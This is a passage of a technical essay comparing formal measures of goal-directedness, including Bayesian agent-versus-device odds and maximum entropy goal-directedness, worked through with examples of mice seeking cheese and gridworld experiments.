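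The bound in the other direction uses a deterministic device whose program is ℓ bits long and a utility function that equals 1 at each step if the system's output matches the device's and 0 if it doesn't. The description of this utility function consists of the device's program plus a short wrapper of k bits. Matching is always the single best action, so an agent with this goal does exactly what the device does. Orseau and colleagues define utility over whole histories of inputs and outputs, so their general framework allows such a goal.

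The copy isn't quite free, because the observer has to learn the agent's error rate. With a flat prior over error rates, T flawless steps have likelihood 1/(T + 1). Adding up over all deterministic devices gives

A ≥ 2^−k × D / (T + 1)

so calling a device an agent costs at most k bits plus ln(T + 1) nats. The second term grows slowly, and is only 13.8 nats after a million steps. Random devices obey a similar bound if the utility function's program lists the results of their coin tosses, at a further cost that grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses.

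Because that term keeps slowly growing, an observer who watched for long enough would classify any system with perfectly repeatable behaviour as a device, even a flawless chess player. Under the flat prior, no agent's likelihood can exceed 1/(T + 1), whereas a correct deterministic device of ℓ bits always has a likelihood of at least 2^−ℓ. For a program of 1,000 bits, the switch to a device verdict would take around 10^301 steps, so it isn't a practical problem. The observer can replace the growing term with a fixed 2.3 nats by reserving a tenth of the agent prior for agents that never err.

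With more data, an observer can still learn which goal fits best among the goals, which rule fits best among the devices, and what the system will probably do next. But once both mixtures predict the system well, each further observation has almost the same probability under both, so the observer stops learning whether the system is an agent. The observer can keep learning this only by restricting the classes, as the gridworld experiments did, and the answer then depends partly on the restriction.

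The choice of programming language also affects the verdict. Theorists usually treat this choice as harmless because translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but here the whole disagreement between the hypotheses is also limited to roughly a fixed number of bits. Some systems can look much more like an agent than a device in a language where planning takes a long program, but none can in a language with a built-in planning instruction, where c is close to zero.

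### Charging for computing time

One objection to the universal prior is that it ignores how long a program takes to run. Dennett's chess player adopts the intentional stance because working through the program is impractical, and the universal prior can't represent that reason. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which Orseau and colleagues suggest as a more computable choice, penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

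Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a description's complexity. A crude planner that looks for the blue balloon by trying every sequence of 36 moves must examine 4^36 sequences, which adds 72 bits, or about 50 nats, to the complexity of describing the agent as a device. Planning methods that solve the grid square by square need far less computation, but in a game like Go every known method needs a lot. The ceiling on the odds for an agent rises with this added complexity.

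Using the speed prior for devices creates a new problem, which Orseau and colleagues point out. The prior over goals penalizes only the length of the goal, not the computation needed to find the best actions. A device that takes a trillion steps to compute its outputs gets a penalty of about 40 bits under the speed prior. An agent whose goal is to produce those same outputs gets no such penalty, and its description is only slightly longer. Slow devices therefore start to look like agents. If every device has a corresponding agent that produces the same outputs, as it does when goals are unrestricted, everything may look like an agent.

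The suggested repair is to double the penalty on goals, from 2^−ℓ(u) to 2^−2ℓ(u). This handles goals that merely copy a device, because a goal that copies a 1,000-bit device now has a penalty of at least 2,000 bits and can score higher than the device only if the device runs for more than about 2^1000 steps.

The repair also changes which real goals count. An agent with goal u costs 2ℓ(u) bits, while the device "plan for u" costs ℓ(u) bits, plus c for the planner, plus the base-2 logarithm of the planner's running time. The agent description is cheaper only when

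ℓ(u) < c + log₂(running time)

or, in words, when the goal is short compared with the work of pursuing it. That's an attractive condition. The rules of go are short and playing well is hard, so a good go player is an agent. Keeping a room near 20 degrees takes almost no planning, so a thermostat has a much weaker claim.

However, doubling the penalty works against complicated goals. A person's preferences might take a million bits to write down, so doubling would add another million. It is hard to see why the complexity of what someone wants should count so heavily against their wanting anything. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor of two only as an example, without deriving it, and their experiments didn't use it.

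### Goals and flaws in planning

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a related difficulty about inferring what people want. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes it as an argument that an observer can't determine a system's utility function from its behaviour alone, and disputes it. The argument treats behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into actions, flaws included. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the goal and the planner from it.

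It seems natural to choose the simplest split. But at least three silly splits are always available:

- a perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what the system does
- a perfectly perverse planner, which always picks the worst action, with that goal reversed
- a planner that ignores its goal altogether and simply outputs the behaviour

Each of these splits takes only a few more bits to describe than the behaviour itself does at its shortest. No split can be much shorter than that, since any split is a way of generating the behaviour. The sensible split, in which a person has ordinary preferences and makes ordinary mistakes, must also specify which actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer, and a simplicity prior can't be relied on to pick it out.

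The reversed split does little harm when measuring whether a system has a goal at all, and to what degree. An observer who can't tell a superb player trying to win from an abysmal one trying to lose is unsure what the goal is, but not how strongly the play is directed at it. A measure can also avoid much of the problem by fixing the planner in advance, as Orseau and colleagues do.

The other two silly splits matter much more. A perfect planner whose goal is to do exactly what the system does is as goal-directed as anything could be, while a planner that ignores its goal is a device. Both produce the same behaviour and are about equally simple, so when every goal is allowed, simplicity can't settle how goal-directed the system is either. This is the same two-sided bound, reached by a different argument.

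The choice of prior can also change the verdict, though less drastically, when all the goals considered are sensible. Suppose a strong chess player never castles. If winning is the only goal considered, each missed chance to castle looks like a mistake and lowers the player's score. If winning without castling is also considered, the same games look nearly flawless. An observer who chooses a prior over goals has to decide what counts as a flaw, and that decision changes how goal-directed the player appears.

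### How rarely a random policy does as well

Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal goals after all, and proposes a measure that asks a different question. Instead of comparing two ways to describe the behaviour, it asks how hard it would be to do as well by chance. The observer picks a goal, together with a prior that represents the system's beliefs about its environment. Then the observer imagines drawing a policy at random, with shorter programs more likely, and finds the probability that it achieves at least as much expected utility as the actual system does. One version of the score is

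log₂(1 / that probability) − (bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs)

for whichever goal and beliefs make it largest. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, the first term is 10 bits.

On this measure, the goal of imitating a policy scores roughly zero. Suppose a policy is an arbitrary table whose shortest description takes 5,000 bits. A random policy matches it with a probability of about 2^−5,000, so the first term is 5,000 bits, but describing the goal "follow this table" also takes about 5,000 bits, which cancels it. Suppose instead that a network plays go so well that only one random policy in 2^5,000 would do as well, and that the rules of go take 1,000 bits to describe. The score is then 4,000 bits. Kosoy suggests reading the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. A device with few internal states has a short description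 and so can't score highly, which is a sensible result for a thermostat.

Kosoy slightly prefers a variant that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest program that does as well, because more of its properties are known. Changing the programming language changes this variant's score by at most a fixed amount. Unlike the odds between two universal classes, the score can grow without limit, so a high enough score can't be due to the choice of language alone.

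A commenter on the post pointed out a weakness in this measure, which is that programs that optimise by brute force can be very short. In the go example, a program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly, given enough time. If the search adds 500 bits to the 1,000 for the rules, a random policy is that program with probability 2^−1,500. The first term is then at most about 1,500, so the network's score is at most about 500, not 4,000. This is the same limit as the planner's ceiling of c bits. The assumption that only one random policy in 2^5,000 plays as well as the network was wrong because it left out programs that nobody could ever run to the end.

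Kosoy replied that this is an important point, that the unlimited version is only a toy model, and that a more realistic measure would count computing time as part of a program's complexity. This essentially replaces the universal prior with the speed prior, which seems right, because a go network is impressive for playing well with limited computation. But the observer then has to decide how many bits each doubling of the running time adds to a program's complexity, and the score depends on that choice. The measure in its present form also can't be computed in general, since no program can find the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary policy.

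Even a perfect score for goal-directedness could leave open what a system would want in situations it avoids. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely, at least locally and up to a change of scale. Another commenter asked what would happen if a bizarre go position that good play never reaches were worth −1.01 instead of −1. The best strategy would stay the same. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, since one can set the utility to zero after any action the agent never takes, but suggested that a modified version might hold.

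### Which processes can be read as agents

McGregor and colleagues drop the weights and ask which systems could be interpreted as ideal agents. In their framework, the goal is always to make some success event happen at least once. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including a random one.

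A reading is more informative when its goal and beliefs make the system's behaviour the only optimal one, because they then determine what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues' lectern-like construction shows that every deterministic system has such a reading, and they prove that no other system does. A policy that acts at random is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it, and therefore the mixture can't be the only optimal one.

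A system with limited abilities may do best by acting randomly. For example, a driver may need to take the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether one has already gone by. Always exiting means taking the first exit, and never exiting means missing both. Without memory, the single best policy is to exit with probability one half each time, which succeeds one time in four. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of this puzzle, known as the absent-minded driver, to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies with the same limitation. Randomness is therefore not always a sign of error, although in the formula for agents in the gridworld, every departure from a best action counts as one.

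Later observations don't undermine these readings. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a system without such limits is optimal for some goal and beliefs, then after any further inputs and outputs, the rest of its behaviour is optimal for an updated version of them. The update is Bayesian, except that it also assumes the system hasn't succeeded yet, because nothing the system does now matters if it has. An observer who adopts even an absurd reading of a deterministic system can therefore keep it forever by updating the attributed goal and beliefs in this way.

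McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that the Bayesian comparison can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents. If being an agent means being optimal for something, they are right, because every system is optimal for something and so would count as an agent.

But a reading affects a Bayesian comparison only if it has enough prior weight, and McGregor and colleagues assign no weights. They list this as a limitation of their framework, which can't yet represent Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They also suspect that it will rarely if ever be fruitful to explain a real system by supposing that it believes any departure from its actual behaviour would be fatal. Their result seriously undermines the comparison only if the prior makes such readings nearly as probable as the devices they imitate. Solomonoff's prior over unrestricted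 goals makes them that probable, unlike a prior limited to four balloons on a grid.

### An answer for a particular observer

Orseau and colleagues intend the result to be subjective, so they would not regard its dependence on the prior as a defect. They suggest tailoring the prior to the observer's background knowledge and computing power. On this view, an engineer who has a machine's wiring diagram and a customer who doesn't can reach different posteriors without either making a mistake.

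If the result is an observer's subjective probability, the formula doesn't have to reveal a hidden fact about the system. But this reading justifies some choices of prior better than others. The penalty for computing time can reflect how fast an observer's computer is, and the list of goals can reflect what the observer knows about that kind of system. It is much less clear what an observer would have to know to prefer half counts to whole counts, or to multiply the penalty for goals by 2 rather than 1.5. When such a choice reverses the verdict, as it does for the random path, the observer doesn't have a subjective probability of 0.92 in any useful sense, and would do better to report how much the odds vary across the priors that seem reasonable.

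## Maximum entropy goal-directedness for a known utility function

MEG removes most of the choices that made the Bayesian verdict unstable. It needs no prior over devices because random action is the only alternative it considers, and it needs no prior over goals if the observer specifies a single utility function. The observer still has to decide how an imperfect optimiser of that utility function would behave, and MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to do this.

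### Modelling an imperfect optimiser

Suppose a mouse can enter one of three tunnels, which hold a whole piece of cheese, half a piece and nothing. These outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the mouse's average utility is 0.8. It might take the whole piece 80 per cent of the time and nothing the other 20 per cent, or the whole piece 60 per cent of the time and the half piece 40 per cent. Many other policies have the same average.

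Under the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, we assume the most random of these policies. With this policy, the mouse takes the whole piece 68 per cent of the time, the half piece 24 per cent and nothing 8 per cent, so it makes the serious mistake less often than the minor one. Any less random policy would build in a further assumption about the mouse, such as that it never enters the empty tunnel. In the error model that Orseau and colleagues use, all mistakes are equally likely, so a mouse with the same average would take the whole piece 73 per cent of the time, and the half piece and nothing 13 per cent each.

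Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a second justification, which treats prediction as a game. The observer announces probabilities, and an adversary then chooses the mouse's true policy from those that fit what the observer knows. Announcing the maximum entropy policy minimises the observer's worst-case expected log loss. In the tunnel example, the expected loss is 0.81 nats whichever policy the adversary picks. An observer who announced the 60–40 policy instead would have an infinite loss the first time the mouse entered the empty tunnel.

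The relevant entropy is causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the system's actions, given what it knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also count randomness in the environment, so the model would predict that the system favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, it would predict that a mouse favours a tunnel merely because the floor sometimes gives way. Researchers still rely on this reasoning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy as the least biased explanation of an expert's behaviour.

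### The definition, with one mouse

For every expected utility that some policy could reach, the observer finds the most random policy that reaches it. Together these policies cover every level of skill, from the worst possible performance to the best. MEG is the predictive gain of whichever one predicts the system best:

MEG = max over m of the average, under the system's own policy, of Σ [ln m(action | situation) − ln(1/k)]

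Here m ranges over the maximum entropy policies, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

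For a single decision, a maximum entropy policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the rationality parameter. The two actions therefore have weights e^β and e^−β. When β is ln 2, the weights are 2 and 1/2, a ratio of four to one, so the model moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. No other β predicts this mouse better. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

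0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

and random guessing gets −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a best-fitting β of infinity and a score of 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice.

The mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time is well over halfway from chance to perfection, but it gets only 28 per cent of the maximum score. The score is easier to understand as a measure of how hard it would be to do this well by luck. Over 100 trials, the mouse's score adds up to 19.3 nats. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that a randomly moving mouse would get the cheese at least 80 times is at most exp(−19.3), or about one in 235 million. The actual probability is about one in 1.8 billion.

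### What MEG changes in Ziebart's method

MEG adapts Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy method of inverse reinforcement learning. As Gleave and Toyer describe it, the method starts with a list of features, such as the time a driver spends on motorways. Many policies would produce the same average feature totals as the demonstrator, and the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy. To find it, an algorithm attaches a penalty weight to each feature and adjusts the weights until the totals match. The final weights also serve as a reward function, because the resulting policy is optimal for that reward plus a bonus for randomness. The method treats the demonstrator's bad choices as random mistakes, so no demonstration gets zero probability.

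MEG starts with a utility function, so it uses a single constraint on expected utility instead of a list of feature totals. It applies this constraint at each attainable level of expected utility in turn. The utility function can have any form, while the original method returns only weighted sums of the chosen features.

Putting a known utility function straight into Ziebart's formula, as researchers often do with neural-network rewards, in effect fixes β at 1. The result then depends on the units of the utility function, which are arbitrary. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, utilities of 1 and −1 give its moves an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities to 2 and −2 changes this to −0.018, so the mouse appears more goal-directed although neither its preferences nor its behaviour has changed.

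For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, changing the scale of the utilities would even change whether it seems to want the cheese. The average is −0.53 with the original utilities, which is better than guessing, but doubling them lowers it to −0.82, which is worse than guessing. It falls because the model now assigns far too little probability to the mouse's mistakes.

MEG avoids this by fitting β. If the utilities double, the best β halves, and the model's predictions stay the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding any constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. Scale was not an issue in the earlier inverse problem, because the algorithm set it when fitting the weights to behaviour.

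### Soft value iteration

When a system makes several decisions, an early action matters mainly for what it makes possible later. An algorithm called soft value iteration accounts for this by working backwards from the last decision.

A mouse is at a fork where each branch leads to a room with two doors. One door in the left room hides cheese worth 1, and the right room has no cheese. If β is ln 4, or about 1.39, an outcome worth 1 has weight 4 and an outcome worth 0 has weight 1. In the left room, the model picks the cheese door with probability 4/5. In the right room, it picks each door with probability 1/2.

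The algorithm then gives each room a soft value:

V(s) = (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the utility received now plus the expected soft value of the next state. The left room's soft value is ln 5 / ln 4, or 1.16, and the right room's is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. Both numbers are higher than the best thing in the room, because soft value includes a bonus for having several options. At the fork, the left branch has weight 5 and the right branch 2, so the model goes left with probability 5/7 and gets the cheese with probability 4/7, or 57 per cent.

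Suppose the real mouse gets the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The model at this β is then less competent than the mouse, so β should rise. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the predictive accuracy with respect to β is exactly

(the system's expected utility) − (the model's expected utility)

which here is 0.90 − 0.57, or 0.33. A step of that size raises β to 1.72, and the model now gets the cheese 65 per cent of the time. The algorithm repeats the backward pass and the step until the two expected utilities match, at a β of 3.30. The mouse's score is then 0.95 nats, out of a possible 1.39 for two two-way choices. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower peak. If the system is perfect, β keeps rising forever, but the score converges to a finite limit.

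These steps require running different policies in the environment, because the algorithm needs the results of the model's actions. Recordings of the system's behaviour can replace its policy but not the environment. MacDermott and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

### Upper and lower limits

A system's score can't be negative. Acting at random is the maximum entropy policy with β = 0, so the best-predicting maximum entropy policy never does worse than random guessing. An online critic found an error in an earlier proof of this lower bound. MacDermott agreed and replaced the proof with the argument above, which is sound.

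The maximum MEG is the sum of ln k over all the decisions, where k is the number of options in each. It is 0.69 nats for one two-way choice and 13.9 nats for ten four-way choices, so a long task allows much higher scores than a short one. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as an amount of evidence, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect evidence. Raw scores are therefore misleading for comparing systems on tasks of different lengths, much as the Bayesian odds favoured the triangle that took the longer route.

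A system also scores zero for any utility function that its actions can't affect. A cock that crows before dawn every day predicts the sunrise perfectly, but the sun would rise anyway. Every policy of crowing or keeping quiet therefore has the same expected utility, so the only candidate is the most random one, which is to crow at random. A purely statistical measure of how crowing and sunrise are related would not show this lack of influence. MEG accounts for it because the observer must supply a causal model, which specifies what depends on what.

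### Only the expected utility matters

In an MDP with a fixed utility function, MEG depends on the system's policy only through that policy's expected utility. This follows from the formulas above, though MacDermott and colleagues do not state it.

The model's log-probability for an action is

ln m(a | s) = β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = β × [utility now + expected V(next state) − V(s)]

Adding this up over a whole run makes most of the terms cancel on average. The expected soft value of the next state appears with a plus sign at one step, and the soft value of that state appears with a minus sign at the following step. What remains is

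average log-probability = β × (the system's expected utility) − β × (average V at the start)

The system doesn't control where it starts, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term depends on the policy only through its expected utility.

At the best β, the model's expected utility equals the system's. The equation then gives the same answer for the system's actions as for the model's own actions, and the model's average log-probability for its own actions is minus its entropy. Therefore

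MEG = (highest possible entropy) − (entropy of the most random policy with the system's expected utility)

For a perfect system, the same formula holds in the limit as β goes to infinity. The cancellation works only if the system sees the whole state, or at least remembers everything it has seen.

To show what the score leaves out in the corridor mouse example, the last column below gives the gain over guessing for an observer who knew the mouse's exact policy.

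| Success with cheese on the right | Success with cheese on the left | MEG | Gain from knowing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The second mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. Its overall success rate is still 80 per cent, so the best β is still ln 2. The average log-probability is ln 0.8 on the right and 0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 on the left, and the mean of these is again −0.50. The model gives both mice an 80 per cent chance of success on either side, so it misses nearly half of what is predictable about the second one.

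The third mouse always goes right. Like the always-left mouse in the maze, it is predictable without seeking cheese, so zero is the correct score if we are measuring cheese-seeking. The second mouse's score of 0.19 is harder to judge. It seems too low if the mouse wants the cheese but has a bad left eye, and reasonable if the mouse mostly just likes going right, but the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

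The derivation also shows that when expected utility rises slightly, the score changes by β times the rise. The best β is positive for any system that does better than chance, so its score rises as its performance improves. Below chance, β is negative and the score rises as performance gets worse. MacDermott mentioned a similar property from memory when answering the online critic, but gave no proof.

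For a single utility function in a single environment, MEG ranks better-than-chance policies in the same order as their average utility. Its scale also accounts for how easily a random policy could do as well. In practice, an evaluator could calculate the score from the system's average utility and a model of the environment, without recording its actions. A weak system that tries its hardest can therefore score the same as a strong one that hardly tries. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing performance with capability.

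### The CliffWorld scores

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and at each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind blows the system an extra square upward. Each step earns 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

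In one experiment the researchers made the goal easier by extending it along the top row and down the right-hand column. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats for a goal region of length one, 21.4 for length two, 16.8 for length three and 18.9 for length four. They say the scores declined because more policies do well when the goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

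That explains the first three scores but not the rise at the end. These scores don't depend on a random starting point, so that can't have caused the rise. The policies are all optimal, so by the formula above their scores can differ only because of the number of equally good alternatives, provided that the runs were equally long. If the algorithm had converged, the longest goal region must have left an optimal policy slightly fewer equally good alternatives than the one before it, even though it made the goal easier to reach.

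The other experiment used policies that made a random move some proportion of the time and otherwise took the best one.

| Proportion of random moves | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.003 |
| 80% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.008 |

A perfect policy for the one-square goal scores 37.8. If one move in ten is random, the score falls to 2.4, even though the policy still takes the best move more than nine times in ten.

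Part of the reason is that this policy makes serious and minor mistakes equally often, whereas a maximum entropy policy rarely makes serious mistakes and often makes minor ones. Suppose a run consists of ten separate choices among four moves. In nine of them a mistake loses 1 point, and in the tenth, at the edge of a cliff, it loses 100. A perfect system scores 13.9 nats. A system that moves at random a tenth of the time errs in 7.5 per cent of its choices and loses 8.2 points on average, nearly all of them at the cliff. The most random policy with the same average loss errs at the cliff only 1.5 per cent of the time, but makes the other nine choices almost at random. It therefore predicts the system's moves in those nine choices little better than chance, and the system's score is only 1.3 nats. If every mistake lost the same number of points, the score would be 10.4.

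So a few damaging mistakes can make a mostly purposeful system look aimless. It is less certain that this explains the whole fall in CliffWorld, because MacDermott and colleagues report neither the length of the runs nor the policies' expected utilities. *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial for imitation, the software library whose algorithm they adapted, uses a narrower CliffWorld with 40 steps. A near-optimal policy there averaged 325 points. Its best run scored 334, which is what 34 steps on the goal square and six elsewhere would add up to. A system that spends most of its time on the goal can recover from an occasional wrong move in a step or two. If the runs behind the table were similar, one random move in ten probably wouldn't have lowered the expected utility enough to explain a score as low as 2.4, and incomplete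 convergence might be partly responsible.

The small rise at the bottom of the table is also odd. It could be convergence error, but the policy could also have become slightly worse than random, since MEG is positive for policies that do worse than random as well as for those that do better. A policy with only a weak tendency to cross the windy cliff may well do worse than one that moves randomly near the start.

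### Pessimisers and ties

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because both performances are equally unlikely to happen by chance. They note that they could give worse-than-random systems negative scores by multiplying by −1, but they left this out for simplicity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does give negative scores to worse-than-random performance.

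Despite several complaints about MEG, the online critic liked that the unsigned version, if based on human values, would give a high score both to a superintelligence that promoted those values and to one that worked against them. Anyone looking for dangerous optimisation would want to find both. But a high score with respect to U doesn't mean that the system favours U.

The same critic objected that a perfect system is guaranteed the maximum score only if its policy is the only optimal one. Suppose a triangle in an open room has ten steps to reach a balloon five squares up and five squares to the right. There are 252 shortest routes. The most random optimal policy picks each of them with equal probability, so any system that always arrives on time scores 13.9 − ln 252, or 8.3 nats. This holds even if the system takes the same route every time. (The paper's appendix describes the most random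 optimal policy as choosing evenly between the best actions at each step. That is true for a single decision, but not here. After four steps to the right there are six routes left, and five of them go up next, so the policy should go up five times in six.)

MacDermott replied that the measure should work this way. Following the only optimal policy is strong evidence of a goal, while following one of many is weaker evidence because it could more easily happen by chance. If a utility function is the same for every outcome, all policies are optimal, and nobody would want to call them all maximally goal-directed. The reply is convincing if MEG is meant to measure evidence of a goal, but less so if it is meant to measure how hard the triangle is trying, since that doesn't depend on the number of routes across the room.

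### Reflexes

Other simple systems besides the thermostat score highly against random action. A mouse whose nerves just turn it towards the stronger smell scores as high as one that reasons about cheese. A stone does too, if the observer treats its direction at each step as a choice among four moves and gives it a utility function that rewards only the fastest way to the ground. The stone moves down at all ten steps and scores the full 13.9 nats. Dennett's objection to the lectern story applies here too, because MEG does not account for what everyone already knew.

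Adding reactive devices to the baseline would fix this, but it would also bring back the need to choose a list of devices and a prior over them. Leaving them out seems reasonable for a large neural network, because nobody can write down a short mechanical rule that predicts it well, but it is a bad choice for thermostats and stones. For systems in between, an observer who finds a high MEG score should probably look for a simple rule before concluding much about goals.

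### Rooms with many exits

The bonus for having several options, seen in the soft value of the mouse's two rooms, can also cause problems. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) study how it affects systems trained with maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for being random as well as for succeeding.

In their simplest example, half of the available actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, one tenth of the actions earn 1 point and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1 point. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose only the actions that earn a point. But that restricts how random the system can be, whereas in the bad state it can act completely at random without losing any more points. With the weight on randomness set to 1, the bad state has the higher soft value.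 Soft actor-critic, a standard maximum entropy algorithm, learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, a common algorithm outside the maximum entropy framework, learned to go to the good one. The same thing happened with a simulated quadcopter, which soft actor-critic learned to fly under simplified physics but not under realistic physics.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that in any MDP with continuous actions, one can add states that turn the maximum entropy policy at a chosen state into any policy, even the worst possible one, without changing the truly optimal policy. More training would not help, because this is a property of the objective itself.

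MEG doesn't train anything, and it fits β to the system, which gives it a protection that these algorithms lacked. In the example with the good and bad states, a β above about 1.2 makes the good state the more likely choice. For a perfect system, β goes to infinity and the bonus for options disappears, but at middling levels of skill the bonus still affects the score.

Suppose a mouse can enter a left room with ten exits, one leading to cheese worth 1 and nine to nothing, or a right room with ten exits that all lead to cheese worth 0.5. The mouse always goes left and finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. The maximum entropy policy with the same average utility goes left only half the time, even though it averages 0.9 in the left room and 0.5 in the right, because the right room has so many acceptable exits. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0.88 nats. An observer who knew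 that the mouse always went left, found the cheese 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chose evenly among the empty exits would gain 1.73 nats over uniform guessing. The maximum entropy model captures only about half of that, mainly because it leaves out the mouse's most obviously purposeful habit, always going left.

The lower figure is partly defensible, because ten easy exits make a mediocre result easier to reach by accident, and a measure of evidence should allow for that. But the mouse never goes near those exits, so a model of limited skill that predicts it will do so half the time describes this mouse's limitations poorly. The problem shrinks as the mouse improves. Above an average of 0.7, the model predicts that the mouse will go left more often than right, and a mouse that never misses the cheese gets the full 3.00 nats.

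## Maximum entropy goal-directedness when the goal is unknown

To calculate MEG for a known utility function, the observer has to say what the system might want. Often nobody can. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences, but has no clear idea in what way. The observer can then test a whole class of utility functions, and the score for the class is the highest score of any member:

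MEG(class) = max over U in the class of MEG(U)

One way to specify the class is to choose target variables, which are features of the world that the system's goal might depend on, such as a user's opinions a month from now. The class then contains every function of those variables.

For the mouse in the corridor, the target might be whether it gets the cheese. Shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score, so there are only three cases to consider: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. The first two always give the same score, because β can be negative, and indifference always gives zero. The mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.19 nats, just as it did when the observer named the goal.

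When there are more than two outcomes, leaving the goal unspecified can change the score. Suppose the mouse choosing between a whole piece of cheese, half a piece and nothing takes the whole piece 60 per cent of the time and the half piece 40 per cent. With utilities fixed at 1, 0.5 and 0, it scores 0.29. If the observer may choose any utilities, the best choice gives the empty tunnel a far lower utility than either piece, so the model predicts that the mouse will almost never enter it. The score then rises to 0.43, which is the most an observer could gain from knowing exactly how often this mouse makes each choice.

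### Systems that follow instructions

A system that takes instructions pursues different goals at different times, and a utility function that depends only on the results can't represent these changes. Suppose a room is at 19 degrees and someone sets the thermostat's dial to 16 or 22 with equal probability. The thermostat heats the room when the dial is at 22 and not when it is at 16. If the only target variable is whether the room gets warmer, a utility function can only give warming a higher, lower or equal utility compared with not warming. In each case the model predicts the same probability of heating at both settings, so it can't predict the thermostat's behaviour better than guessing, and the thermostat's goal-directedness score is zero.

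If the observer adds the dial to the target variables, the class of utility functions includes one that rewards a room for matching the dial's setting, and the thermostat scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues allow target variables that the system can't affect, such as the dial, as long as there is also at least one that it can.

But the larger class also contains utility functions that reward heating at both settings, and others that reward a mismatch between the room and the dial. A heater that is always on therefore also scores 0.69, as does a thermostat wired backwards. When the instruction is among the targets, a high score shows that the system responds predictably to instructions, but not that it obeys them.

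### Fitting the utility function and β together

A large class is too big to search one utility function at a time. MacDermott and colleagues represent the class by a neural network that takes a state as input and gives its utility as output. Each setting of the network's parameters, written θ, is one utility function. Their second algorithm adjusts θ and β together by repeating these steps:

1. Run soft value iteration with the current θ and β to get the model's policy.
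2. Calculate g_β, the system's expected utility minus the model's.
3. Calculate g_θ, which is the same difference for the slope of the utility with respect to θ.
4. Update β ← β + α × g_β and θ ← θ + α × g_θ, where α is the step size.

The last line of the published algorithm, θ ← β + α × g_θ, has a misprint. As printed, it would overwrite every network parameter with a number close to β at each step. Gleave and Toyer give the correct form, which updates θ from its previous value.

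The published g_θ also lacks a factor of β. The model depends on θ only through β times the utility, so the gradient of the predictive accuracy with respect to θ is β × g_θ. Leaving out the factor changes only the length of the step while β is positive, but if β became negative, the step would go in the wrong direction and make the predictions worse.

In the three-tunnel example, let θ be a table of three utilities, all starting at zero, with β and α both 1. The model first chooses each tunnel a third of the time. The mouse chooses the whole piece 60 per cent of the time, the half piece 40 per cent, and the empty tunnel never. Subtracting the model's frequencies from the mouse's gives g_θ values of 0.27, 0.07 and −0.33. After one step the model chooses the three outcomes 42, 35 and 23 per cent of the time. β doesn't change in this step, because all three utilities were equal. Further steps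 bring the model closer to the mouse's frequencies, while the utility of the empty tunnel keeps falling. On a grid, the same rule raises the utility of squares that the system visits more often than the model does, and lowers the utility of the others.

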